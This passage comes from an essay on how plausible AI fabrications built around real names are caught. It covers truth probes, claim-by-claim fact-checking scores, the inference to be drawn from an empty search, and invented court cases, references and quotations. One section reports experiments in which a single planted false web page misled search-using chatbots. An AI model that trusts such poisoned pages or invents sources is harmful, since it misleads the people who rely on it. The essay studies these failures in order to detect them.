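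Dies and colleagues measured whether a probe's verdicts on true statements stayed the same. They didn't measure how many false statements it caught, so their results don't show that familiar names hide falsehoods from a probe. Their data included real names in false combinations, such as the claim that Palembang is in the Dominican Republic. A model can reject that claim if it knows that Palembang is in Indonesia. To reject the Bergen lecture in the same way, it would need to know where Bohr was that day.

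The experiment doesn't show whether the probe would label the Bergen lecture "neither", which seems the suitable category because the model has no information either way. The probe learned that category from fictional and invented names, so it might classify a sentence about Bohr and Bergen as true because the names are familiar, or as "neither" because nothing connects them.

### What a probe detects

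A high probe score could mean that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, that the statement conflicts with something the model has learned, or that the names are unfamiliar. The table shows which statements an ideal probe of each kind would flag, assuming the model knows Bohr's biography but not his diary.

| Statement | Missing knowledge | Conflict with knowledge | Unfamiliar names |
|---|---|---|---|
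| Bohr was born in Stockholm. (False) | No | Yes | No |
| Bohr lectured in Norminsk. (Invented city) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bohr lectured in Bergen on 12 May 1926. (Invented event) | Yes | No | No |
| A real but obscure lecture by Bohr in Oslo | Yes | No | No |

Only a probe for missing knowledge would catch the Bergen lecture. A probe that detects conflict would be good at rejecting absurd falsehoods and mistakes about well-known facts. The directions that Ferrando and colleagues found for known and unknown names would be more useful for catching Norminsk than for catching the Bergen lecture.

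Truth probes trained on general knowledge seem closest to detecting conflict, though the match isn't exact. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that they capture the overlap between what is true and what people widely accept, because models learn mainly by imitating human writing. Such a probe might accept a popular misconception for the same reason it accepts a fact.

Plausible falsehoods are a further difficulty for probes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied truth probes to claims that people believed in earlier eras and warns that the probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. A separate probe, trained to distinguish claims people in an era believed from claims they considered false, had a direction almost at right angles to the truth probe's. The two probes therefore measured largely different things, but this doesn't show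 exactly what either measured.

Obeso and colleagues' probes seem closer to detecting missing knowledge. Their training labels counted a claim as hallucinated if Claude found it false or could not verify it. The probes also worked on maths problems, where unfamiliar names can't be the explanation. Larger models, which know more, made better detectors even for text that other models had written. But this evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not test the three explanations against each other.

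If the inference is right, these probes have the best chance of flagging an entity-grounded fabrication, but they would also flag some true statements because they detect missing knowledge. In the last two rows of the table, for example, such a probe would flag both Bohr's real lecture in Oslo and the invented one in Bergen, and someone would have to consult the records to tell them apart.

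## Does checking against sources catch them?

A fact-checker who finds Bohr's diary for May 1926 can reject the Bergen lecture, however plausible it sounds. This is the main advantage of checking a claim against sources instead of judging the text or the model that wrote it. But checking works only if someone recorded what happened and the checker can find the record.

### Splitting a text into claims

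Long answers often mix true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole text isn't very useful. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced what has become the standard procedure. A language model first splits the text into atomic claims, which are short statements that each contain one fact. A search program then looks for relevant passages in a trusted source, such as Wikipedia. Finally, a person or another language model labels each claim as supported or not supported by those passages. (Some similar systems use an entailment classifier for the last step.) The text's score is the share of its claims that have support:

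score = supported claims ÷ all claims

Suppose a chatbot writes, "The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who won the Nobel Prize in 1922, lectured on quantum theory in Bergen, Norway, on 12 May 1926." A checker might split and label the sentence like this:

| Atomic claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Niels Bohr was Danish. | Supported |
| Niels Bohr was a physicist. | Supported |
| Niels Bohr won the Nobel Prize in 1922. | Supported |
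| Bergen is in Norway. | Supported |
| Niels Bohr lectured in Bergen. | Not supported |
| The lecture was about quantum theory. | Not supported |
| The lecture took place on 12 May 1926. | Not supported |

The score is 4/7, or 57%. The first four claims pass because Bohr and Bergen are real, and they would pass no matter what he had supposedly done there.

The labels are more useful than the score because they show that the lecture is the problem. If the chatbot added ten true facts about Bohr's career, the score would rise to 14/17, or 82%, even though the invented lecture would still be in the text. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the system, notes that the formula gives every claim equal weight. In the false story about Holmen, his home town would count as much as his supposed murder conviction.

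Plausibility doesn't affect the score if the labels are right. If the chatbot had replaced its claim that Bohr lectured on quantum theory with an absurd one, the score would still be 57%, because the sources support neither claim. False details lower the score, since each one adds an unsupported claim.

Min and colleagues asked chatbots for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages, and hired people to check the claims against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 58% of the claims in a ChatGPT biography, ranging from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

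Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated the process. They had ChatGPT label the claims in biographies written by InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model. Human checkers had given these biographies a score of 42%. ChatGPT's labels gave a score of 82% when it saw no source passages, and 48% when it saw passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Most of its remaining mistakes were unsupported claims that it accepted, which is the worse kind of mistake for someone trying to catch a fabrication.

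The best automated versions came within two percentage points of the human average, but a checker can match that average while mislabeling many claims. If it accepted ten false claims and rejected ten true ones, the errors would cancel out.

### True claims in a false story

Splitting a text also removes the connections between its claims. Suppose a different physicist lectured in Bergen on 12 May 1926. If the program produced the claim "A lecture took place in Bergen on 12 May 1926", the sources would support it, even though Bohr wasn't there.

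Chiang and Lee (2024) studied a common version of this problem in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. They collected 500 names from Wikipedia that several people share, gave language models five Wikipedia passages for each name, and asked for a biography. For "Dick Hanley", a version of Llama 2 combined the birth date of a swimmer born in 1936 with the death date of an American football figure who died in 1970. The biography described a man who never existed, but it scored 100% when each claim was checked separately, because one of the two men's pages supported each claim.

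Chiang and Lee's remedy, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits the group and checks all of the group's claims against that page alone. Annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models in both ways:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98% | 92% |
| Llama 2 13B | 95% | 78% |
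| Tulu 2 13B | 92% | 83% |

Llama beat Tulu on the original score because it copied more sentences from the passages, but it was worse at keeping people with the same name apart. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person. When people did the checking, the new score lowered Llama's result by 16 points. An automated version lowered it by only 9, so it missed nearly half of the problem. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may mix up people with the same name less often.

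A text can also mislead even when every claim is about the right person. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They had GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write a new story connecting them in the new order. In one example, Mike was violent towards Amy before they broke up and she went out with John. The false version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

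Zheng and colleagues then tested whether existing methods scored the true summaries higher than the rearranged ones. All the methods had access to the original book text or episode transcript.

| Method | What it checks | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Atomic claims | 0.50 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | The whole text | 0.64 |
| DoveScore | Atomic claims and the order of events | 0.65 |

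FActScore did no better than guessing, as one would expect when every atomic claim is true. DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own remedy. It separates events from descriptions that don't depend on time, such as a person's nationality, and combines three measurements:

DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

E is the share of events with support, D is the share of descriptions with support, and α is the share of claims that are events. The order score, O, is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order.

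For example, Bohr published his model of the atom in 1913, opened his institute in Copenhagen in 1921 and won the Nobel Prize in 1922. Suppose a text claims that he won the prize, then published the model, and then opened the institute. All three events are real, so its FActScore is 100%. But two of the three pairs of events are in the wrong order, so O and the DoveScore are both 0.33.

The remedy helped very little. DoveScore scored 0.65, while the same model scored 0.64 by comparing the texts as a whole. When only 5% to 15% of the pairs were out of order, DoveScore fell to 0.58. A stronger model might sort events more accurately, since GPT-4o mini was small even in 2024.

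The Bergen lecture should be easier to catch than these stories because at least one of its atomic claims is false. But a checker may find no evidence for or against that claim.

### What an empty search proves

A lack of support doesn't make a claim false. How much an empty search proves depends on how likely the search would have been to find a real event. Let p be the chance, before the search, that the event happened, and r the chance that the search would find it if it did. If a search never returns a false confirmation, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the event happened despite an empty search:

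p × (1 − r) ÷ [p × (1 − r) + (1 − p)]

Suppose the Bergen lecture is as likely to be real as invented, so p is 0.5. If the search would find a real lecture 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability that the lecture is real to 0.025 ÷ 0.525, or about 5%. If it would find one only 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 0.35 ÷ 0.85, or about 41%.

The table shows the remaining chance for other starting points.

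| Chance of finding a real event | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 5% | 31% |
| 80% | 2% | 17% | 64% |
| 30% | 7% | 41% | 86% |

False claims about events that would have been widely reported are therefore easy to refute. If a Norwegian father had killed two of his sons, newspapers across the country would have covered it. If a search of their archives had a 99% chance of finding the case, an empty result would reduce a 50% probability that it happened to about 1%. When noyb found nothing about Holmen, that was strong evidence that ChatGPT had invented the story. A Wednesday lecture in 1926 might have left only a line in a local newspaper that nobody has digitised, so finding nothing would be weaker evidence that it was invented.

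The more believable a checker finds a claim, the more thoroughly they need to search before rejecting it. They can reject the talking whales without searching, but not the lecture.

Min and colleagues' annotators had to interpret missing evidence too. The researchers examined 30 claims from Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, that had been labelled unsupported. In seven cases, nothing on Wikipedia directly contradicted the claim, and the annotators relied on the fact that Wikipedia didn't mention it. One claim was that Julia Faye had appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, which neither her page nor the film's page mentioned. That omission is reasonable evidence against the claim, because Wikipedia often lists an actor's films. Another claim was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity, which a short biography could easily leave out.

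Three of the 30 labels were wrong. Perplexity correctly stated that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of *Românul*, a Romanian newspaper. The fact was on the newspaper's Wikipedia page but not on his, so the search was too narrow.

Specific claims make searching easier. Someone checking whether Bohr ever lectured in Bergen would have to search decades of records, but a date narrows the search to a few days. Suppose a real lecture on 12 May 1926 had a 60% chance of appearing in a local newspaper, 50% in the museum's annual report and 40% in Bohr's letters. If these chances were independent, a search of all three would find the lecture with probability:

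1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.88

Finding nothing would then lower the probability that the event happened from 50% to about 11%. The true figure would probably be higher, because a small event that the newspaper didn't report is also more likely to be missing from the other records.

A date can also help the checker find a contradiction. A letter that places Bohr in Copenhagen all day on 12 May would refute the claim that he lectured in Bergen that day, but not the claim that he once lectured there. The checker should still search without the date, in case the lecture was real and the chatbot only got the day wrong.

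### An autobiography checked against the records

Most of what happens in a person's life leaves no public record. Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, had unusually detailed records because the memoir was about her own life. In 2025, she used several OpenAI models to draft a book of 366 first-person entries, each built around a story from her life. According to the surviving logs, the models received a template, two sample entries with personal facts, and a quotation for each day, but not her records.

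In July 2026, AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude compared the main scene of every entry with Renze's two memoirs, 353,000 words of her writing and talks, and several smaller sources. She settled four disputed points herself.

| Verdict | Meaning | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The records confirm the scene | 12 (3%) |
| Weak | Real people or settings, but an unsupported scene | 227 (62%) |
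| Unverified | No connection to the records | 108 (30%) |
| Contradicted | The records show that something in it is false | 19 (5%) |

Of the entries, 354 (96.7%) failed verification. The largest group closely resembles entity-grounded fabrication. One contradicted entry describes Renze taking a motorhome trip to Disney with her children. She had lived in a motorhome at Disney World, but the children were invented.

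The high failure rate is unsurprising, because the models had to write personal stories with almost no information about her. Even with two memoirs to consult, the agents could directly refute only 19 of the 354 failed entries. The other 335 failed because the agents found no support for them.

Some of those 335 scenes may have happened, but a model without her records could only have described them by luck. If one in ten of its guesses were true, and the records covered 30% of the real scenes, an unsupported scene would have about a 7% chance of being real.

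Since a language model had assigned the labels, Renze had two other AI raters each check a sample of 60 entries. One failed 58 entries and the other failed 59, which supported the overall result. They agreed less with the original audit on the type of failure, giving the same label in 63% and 82% of cases. Most disagreements involved the "weak" category. In one entry, Renze worked 80-hour weeks at Evernote, a software company. She did work there, but the raters disagreed on whether a real employer was enough to count as a real setting.

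Renze also repeated the experiment with newer models, using the original instructions for 60 of the days. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 120 entries between them, and none contained a scene that the raters could verify. When GPT-5.4 also received excerpts from her records and instructions to use only confirmed material, 10 of its 60 entries passed.

The excerpts came from a simple keyword search, so some may not have contained a suitable story. The raters saw only these excerpts and may have missed support elsewhere in the records. They marked no entries as contradicted, which is consistent with the idea that proving a scene false takes extensive records. The audit covers only one person's life, so results for other people could differ.

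### What web search adds

Web search gives a chatbot some of the evidence a fact-checker would use. In Min and colleagues' tests, Perplexity scored 71.5% on biographies, compared with 58.3% for ChatGPT without search. Perplexity could have scored close to 100% by copying from the right Wikipedia pages. Its citations did not help readers find the errors, since 36% of its supported sentences and 38% of its unsupported ones had a citation.

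Search can also make a chatbot more likely to answer. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, regularly tests ten leading chatbots on false claims circulating online. The Decoder reports that the chatbots repeated the false claim in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% a year later, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the change to web access and to developers making the chatbots answer more questions.

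These figures imply that the share of responses that rejected the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the error rate rose from 26% to 35%, so much of the apparent doubling came from chatbots answering questions they would previously have refused.

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a later, more encouraging test, in which chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

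In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking chatbots about claims it was investigating. Reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutrally worded question just before publishing each fact check and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, 32 of them about pictures or videos. Full Fact did not give the total number of questions, so the error rate is unknown.

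Some of the chatbots' answers were themselves specific, plausible fabrications. When asked about a video of a fire in Glasgow, ChatGPT matched it to footage from an Israeli news outlet and gave an exact date in October 2024 and a street in Tel Aviv. When asked whether Prince William had challenged Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, over the city's priorities, a Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports. It then falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and cited fake news articles as evidence.

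Published corrections often helped. One Gemini model claimed that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons, then corrected itself, citing Full Fact's article. But they didn't always work. Grok withdrew a quotation it had falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor. Fact-checkers probably wouldn't have published a correction about the Bergen lecture, because they rarely investigate routine events that nobody has heard of.

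OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer access instead of the ordinary apps. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI also noted that some prompts linked to social media posts without including the image or video. The trial is therefore better evidence of how search can go wrong than of how often it does in the apps most people use.

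Chatbots did better on more established topics. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, researchers asked several models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. No model repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive civic questions, though some presented outdated information as current.

### False pages that confirm a fabrication

The calculation for an empty search assumed that a search never confirms an invented event. Swedish researchers created an exception by inventing a disease and putting symptoms, scientific texts and a history for it online. ta3's *AI naletela na vymyslenú chorobu a rozdávala zdravotné rady* (2026) reports that leading chatbots treated the disease as real and gave health advice about it.

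If a search has a chance c of finding a false page that confirms an invented event, the chance that an event is real after a search confirms it is:

p × r ÷ [p × r + (1 − p) × c]

Suppose p is 0.5 and c is 10%. A confirmation then raises the chance that a well-recorded event happened to 90% if r is 95%, but raises it to only 75% for an obscure event with r at 30%. Obscure events are therefore harder both to confirm and to refute.

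Nobody knows the value of c, but AI may be raising it. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. Invented court cases and references can also end up in published documents, where a later search may find them.

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, measured how much a single false article can mislead models. They generated four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, so that models could not answer questions about them from memory. The models could search and read without limit. In half of the tests, the researchers placed one false article at the top of the first search results. It contained details such as made-up statistics, studies or quotations.

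| Model | Correct without the added article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65% | 18% |
| o3 | 48% | 17% |
| o1 | 39% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 4% |

The true information was still available, usually in several independent articles, while the false claims typically appeared in only one. The models rarely took advantage of this. GPT-5 averaged 6.5 searches and page views per question without the false article and 6.6 with it. The models also remained highly confident in their wrong answers.

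People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, though the sample was small and came from one of the worlds. The questions were therefore answerable, and comparing sources could expose the false article.

Every planted article was plausible, so we can't tell from the experiment whether absurd ones would have done less harm. Shah and Ozgur tested only the top search position and didn't specifically instruct the models to compare sources. Newer models, or models given that instruction, might do better. Because the models had no prior knowledge of the fictional worlds, the test is a fairly good match for obscure events.

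Comparing sources helps only if they are independent. Ten websites that copied the same false report about Bohr would add little evidence beyond the original. A checker would need to trace the report back to a source such as a newspaper from May 1926.

Even an accurate page can mislead a chatbot. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took search results and added accurate documents that answered a slightly different question from the one asked. Across 12 combinations of models and tests, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points and by as much as 17.3. The effect was stronger when the document looked more like an answer. Similarly, a chatbot checking the Bergen lecture might find a real report of Bohr lecturing in another Norwegian city and treat it as confirmation.

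## Where have fabrications slipped through in practice, and who caught them?

Invented papers have appeared in reference lists, and invented experts have appeared in news stories. Invented cases have reached judges, even though courts are among the best places to check a claim against sources. Lawyers cite earlier rulings by name, court and date, and large databases hold those rulings. Each side also gains by finding the other's mistakes.

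### Invented court cases

In 2023, two lawyers suing the airline Avianca filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up, such as *Martinez v. Delta Airlines*. The case names included real airlines, and the opinions were attributed to real judges. When Avianca and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted text of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions about hallucinated material, includes the incident.

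Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had found 2,334 court cases involving hallucinated material by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Charlotin generally counts a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material.

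A British barrister's list, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes one of them, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, in which a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

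A June 2026 order on a dispute over legal fees in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* gives an unusually detailed account of how invented cases get through. Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi listed six invented cases that lawyers for both sides had cited in three filings. One was *Riley v. City of Tupelo*, cited with a docket number, a database number and a decision date of 18 May 2023. Tupelo is a real city in the court's district, and a lawyer defending another Mississippi city might well cite a case about it.

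The docket number of another invented case, *Buckner v. Walker*, contained the letters "SA", as did the docket number of the real case. If these are Aycock's initials, as they appear to be, the citation attributed the invented ruling to the same judge who was going to read it.

Four lawyers had signed the filings. The two who drafted them had used AI tools and hadn't checked the cases. The other two, the local lawyers for each side, hadn't reviewed the filings, and one had let his colleague add his signature to documents he hadn't seen. The court discovered the problem when it couldn't find the cases. All four said they first learned of the fake cases in their own filings from the court's order in December 2025. Aycock doesn't mention either side challenging the other's citations.

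One of the local lawyers then checked every citation her side had filed. Beyond the problems on the court's first list, she found misstatements of the law, a fake quotation and a second use of one of the invented cases.

Knowing about the risk didn't make the lawyers check. One drafter ignored her firm's policy requiring lawyers to verify the software's output. The other said she hadn't known that AI could invent cases, which Aycock did not believe. Two months after apologising in court, the same lawyer filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy case containing more invented cases and statutes.

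### Real cases with false contents

An invented case is easy to check. Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, offers a free program that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it can't find. But Hicks points out that the program can't check whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument, so someone has to read the case.

This limitation is becoming more important. In February 2026, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). These errors attribute invented content to a real ruling, so the name, court and date are all correct when someone looks them up.

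In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*, a trademark case in Pennsylvania, Kearney (2026) recounts how his staff found eight defective citations in a motion. The cited authorities did not support the argument, came from the wrong jurisdiction or did not contain the quoted words. The opposing lawyers, who responded two weeks after the motion was filed, flagged only one false quotation, attributed to a real 1957 Pennsylvania decision.

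The order doesn't say how many citations the opposing lawyers looked up. They may have checked only a few, or read several of the cases and missed the errors. Judge Kearney warned that there might be others beyond the eight apparent ones.

The lawyer responsible for the motion had asked a new law clerk to confirm all the citations. The clerk had done the research with AI tools from LexisNexis, a major legal publisher. Legal research tools like these search real documents before they answer, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found they still had hallucination rates of 17% to 33%.

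Opposing parties have caught errors in other cases. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the plaintiff noticed that a government lawyer's filing contained fabricated quotations and misrepresented earlier rulings, and the court agreed. In a New York mortgage appeal, the lender's lawyer spotted six nonexistent cases in the borrower's first brief. The borrower's lawyer called them formatting errors and then cited more nonexistent cases. The borrower's filings eventually contained 23 fake citations, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*.

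Even a warning doesn't guarantee a proper correction. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American anti-pornography group, represented a client suing Nevada brothels. According to the judge's account, quoted in Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026), a local lawyer had used AI to help write a motion, and one of the defendants told the court that it contained nonexistent sources, false quotations and cases that did not support the argument. The reply brief also contained misquotations. After the defendant pointed those out, NCOSE's lawyers filed a corrected motion that still contained AI hallucinations.

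Two of the remaining errors concerned a central argument, that a contract signed under threat is automatically void in Nevada. The corrected motion cited a case called *Cross*, which doesn't exist, and one called *Marcum*, which doesn't discuss the issue. Techdirt also quotes the judge as saying that the client's new local lawyer could find no Nevada law to support the argument, so apparently no real cases could have replaced the false citations.

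That differs from the Mississippi case, in which one lawyer insisted that her legal points were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave her no credit for this, but a correct point can make a fake case harder to catch. A judge who already knows that a legal point is correct has less reason to look up the case behind it than a judge who finds the point surprising.

Lawyers have also filed invented evidence. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) describes a criminal appeal in New Mexico in which a lawyer's brief included testimony from four witnesses who did not exist. It also attributed false testimony to three real people, including a man who supposedly said he had received threats from the defendant. A case-law database can't expose false testimony, so a checker has to compare the brief closely with the trial record.

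### References to papers that don't exist

Invented academic references often borrow real authors and journals. To measure how often ChatGPT invents references, researchers at Deakin University in Australia asked it to write six literature reviews about depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, and checked all 176 references (Mallett 2025, in *Study*).

| Result | References | Share of all 176 |
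|---|---|---|
| Real and accurate | 77 | 44% |
| Real, with at least one error | 64 | 36% |
| Invented | 35 | 20% |

The errors in references to real papers included wrong dates, wrong page numbers and broken DOIs, the permanent codes that identify papers online. A careful reader can usually still find these papers, unlike the invented ones.

ChatGPT supplied a DOI for more than 94% of the invented references. Of these DOIs, 64% led to real papers on unrelated subjects and 36% were invalid. The percentages imply a total of about 33 DOIs.

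A program that tested only whether each DOI worked would therefore have passed about 21 of the 35 fabricated references. It would also have rejected some real papers with broken DOIs. A better program would compare the title and authors in each reference with those of the paper its DOI leads to. Court citations need the same check, because the volume and page given for an invented case may lead to a real case with a different name.

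The DOIs made these references easier to expose, because one click either fails or opens the wrong paper. Without a DOI, a checker has to search several databases for the title and decide when to stop. But a DOI probably makes a reference look more authentic to readers who don't click it.

The Deakin researchers checked every reference, so their 20% measures how often ChatGPT invented references in that task. It doesn't show how many fake references end up in published work, because the researchers generated the reviews for the study and no editor or peer reviewer could catch them. The sample is also small and covers only three mental health conditions, and the version of ChatGPT tested dates from 2025 or earlier.

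Fake references get through, including in government documents. In May 2026, Techdirt reported that South Africa had withdrawn an AI policy that contained fake citations.

### Invented experts and false quotations

A news story can attribute an opinion to a real organisation without giving readers a source to check. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that websites including WinBuzzer and Wander had published false quotations attributed to it. It also noted an Associated Press report about a Wyoming newspaper reporter who had filed at least seven stories containing AI-generated quotations attributed to six people.

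In June 2026, EFF reported that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five EFF experts in two months, among them Sarah Chen and Javier Morales, none of whom existed. One of the articles was about police cameras, a subject on which a digital rights group could easily have an opinion. After EFF tried to contact the site, the site published another story quoting an EFF executive director who didn't exist either.

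The organisation was real and the names were ordinary. EFF could reject the quotations at once because it knew who worked there, just as Holmen knew that the story about his sons was false. Other readers would have had to check a staff list or write to EFF, and few would do that for one quotation in a short article. EFF did not establish how the site produced the stories, and acknowledged that a person might have made up the quotations without AI.

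An invented employee is easier to check than a false quotation from a real one. EFF can confirm that it never employed Sarah Chen. If the site had quoted a real employee, a staff list would have seemed to support the quotation. That employee may have given dozens of interviews, many of them unrecorded, and might be the only person who could say for certain that the quoted interview never happened.

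### Did nobody look, or did looking fail?

The three settings differ in how easily someone can settle the question.

| Fabrication | Where to check | Can a check settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented court case | Case-law database | Nearly always |
| False quotation from a real ruling | Text of the ruling | Yes, with careful reading |
| Invented academic paper | DOI, journal and library records | Usually |
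| Invented expert at a real organisation | The organisation | Usually, if it replies |
| False quotation from a real person | Recordings, or the person | Sometimes |
| Small local event | Newspapers, letters and archives | Often not |

One explanation for the court cases is that nobody looked for the fabrications. The Mississippi case supports this, since none of the four lawyers checked the six cases before filing, and the court exposed the fabrications just by trying to find the cases. The lawyer in New Mexico also admitted that he hadn't verified the facts or the law in his brief.

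The explanation works less well for misused cases and false quotations. In Pennsylvania, the opposing lawyers examined at least part of the motion but reported only one problem. NCOSE's lawyers had a list of specific errors and still left two false citations in the corrected version. The judge found that they had not read the opponent's brief when they reviewed the first reply, so carelessness explains some of their errors. But one of them drafted the corrected motion herself after several warnings, and it still cited a case that didn't exist.

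It helps to separate the two steps:

chance of being caught = chance that someone checks × chance that the check succeeds

Suppose readers check 10% of claims. If a check exposes 98% of invented court cases but only 30% of invented local events, readers will catch about 10% of the cases and 3% of the events. Most of both get through. If readers checked every claim, they would catch 98% of the cases but still only 30% of the events. More checking would almost solve the first problem and leave most of the second. (The percentages are illustrative.)

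Plausibility can affect both steps. *Riley v. City of Tupelo* looks like thousands of real cases, so a lawyer who checks only what seems wrong would let it through. Even when nobody checked a citation, its plausibility may have been the reason.

The evidence from courts can't show how much plausibility helped these fabrications get through, though. The lawyers in Mississippi didn't read the citations and find them convincing. Some of them didn't read the filings at all, and would probably have signed one that cited an absurd case.

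Someone also needs a reason to check. An opponent in court can win money or discredit the other side by finding a fake case, and a judge needs to read a ruling before relying on it. Readers of a literature review seldom gain anything by checking its references. When a news story includes an invented quotation, the person or organisation quoted may be the only one who knows it is false and has a motive to object. If the quotation were from Niels Bohr about his lecture in Bergen, nobody with first-hand knowledge would be left to dispute it.

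### Why counts of caught cases mislead

In every case in Charlotin's database, somebody found the fabrication or at least raised a suspicion that the court took seriously. If a judge looked up a false quotation and missed the problem, the case would not appear there. The database therefore contains many successful checks but hardly any failed ones, which makes checking look more reliable than it is.

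Charlotin says the full number of fake citations is "necessarily wider" than the number he tracks. Nobody knows how much wider, so his figures can't give a detection rate:

detection rate = fabrications caught ÷ (fabrications caught + fabrications missed)

The count of 2,334 caught cases doesn't show what share of fabrications courts catch. That share would be 90% if courts had missed about 260 cases, and 10% if they had missed about 21,000. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered, but that is a judgement about the size of the problem, not a measurement of what courts miss.

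The same difficulty affects trends. In February, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) cited Charlotin's database and wrote that hallucinated citations showed "no sign of abating". His later figures fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. He may well be right, since newer models are more likely to answer "I don't know" and many now search before answering.

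But a shift towards subtler errors could produce the same pattern. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 invented cases and 1,000 false quotations in one year, and courts catch 60% of the invented cases and 10% of the false quotations. The database will gain 700 entries. If lawyers file 500 invented cases and 1,500 false quotations the next year, and courts catch them at the same rates, the database will gain only 450 entries, 36% fewer, although the total number of fabrications hasn't changed.

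Delays also make the latest figures look low. The Mississippi lawyers filed their briefs in November 2025, but the judge did not rule on sanctions until June 2026. Charlotin finds some decisions months after courts issue them. His total stood at 1,455 on 17 May 2026. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, about 1,630 of the cases now counted were decided by that day, so he must have added roughly 175 of them later. A similar addition to the third quarter could eliminate its drop from the second.

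Uneven access to court information also distorts the count. Robert reports that Charlotin's coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information is more accessible there. A country may have few entries because its lawyers are careful or because it publishes few of its decisions.

Even a biased count is harder to obtain for academic references and news than for court filings, because courts issue written orders that name the false citation and often explain how it got there. A reader who finds a fake reference may ignore it, and a website can delete a false quotation without telling anyone.

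Two independent checks of the same documents would give a rough idea of what each had missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations:

estimated total = found by the first checker × found by the second ÷ found by both

Suppose one checker finds 30 fabrications in a set of briefs and another finds 20, with 15 in common. The estimated total is 40. Together they found 35, so about five remain. The calculation assumes that every fabrication is equally easy to find, which is unlikely. If ten were so believable that neither checker looked them up, those ten would not change any of the three counts, and the estimate would be too low. Planting known fabrications among real citations would avoid this problem, because the researchers would know how many of the planted ones the checkers had missed.
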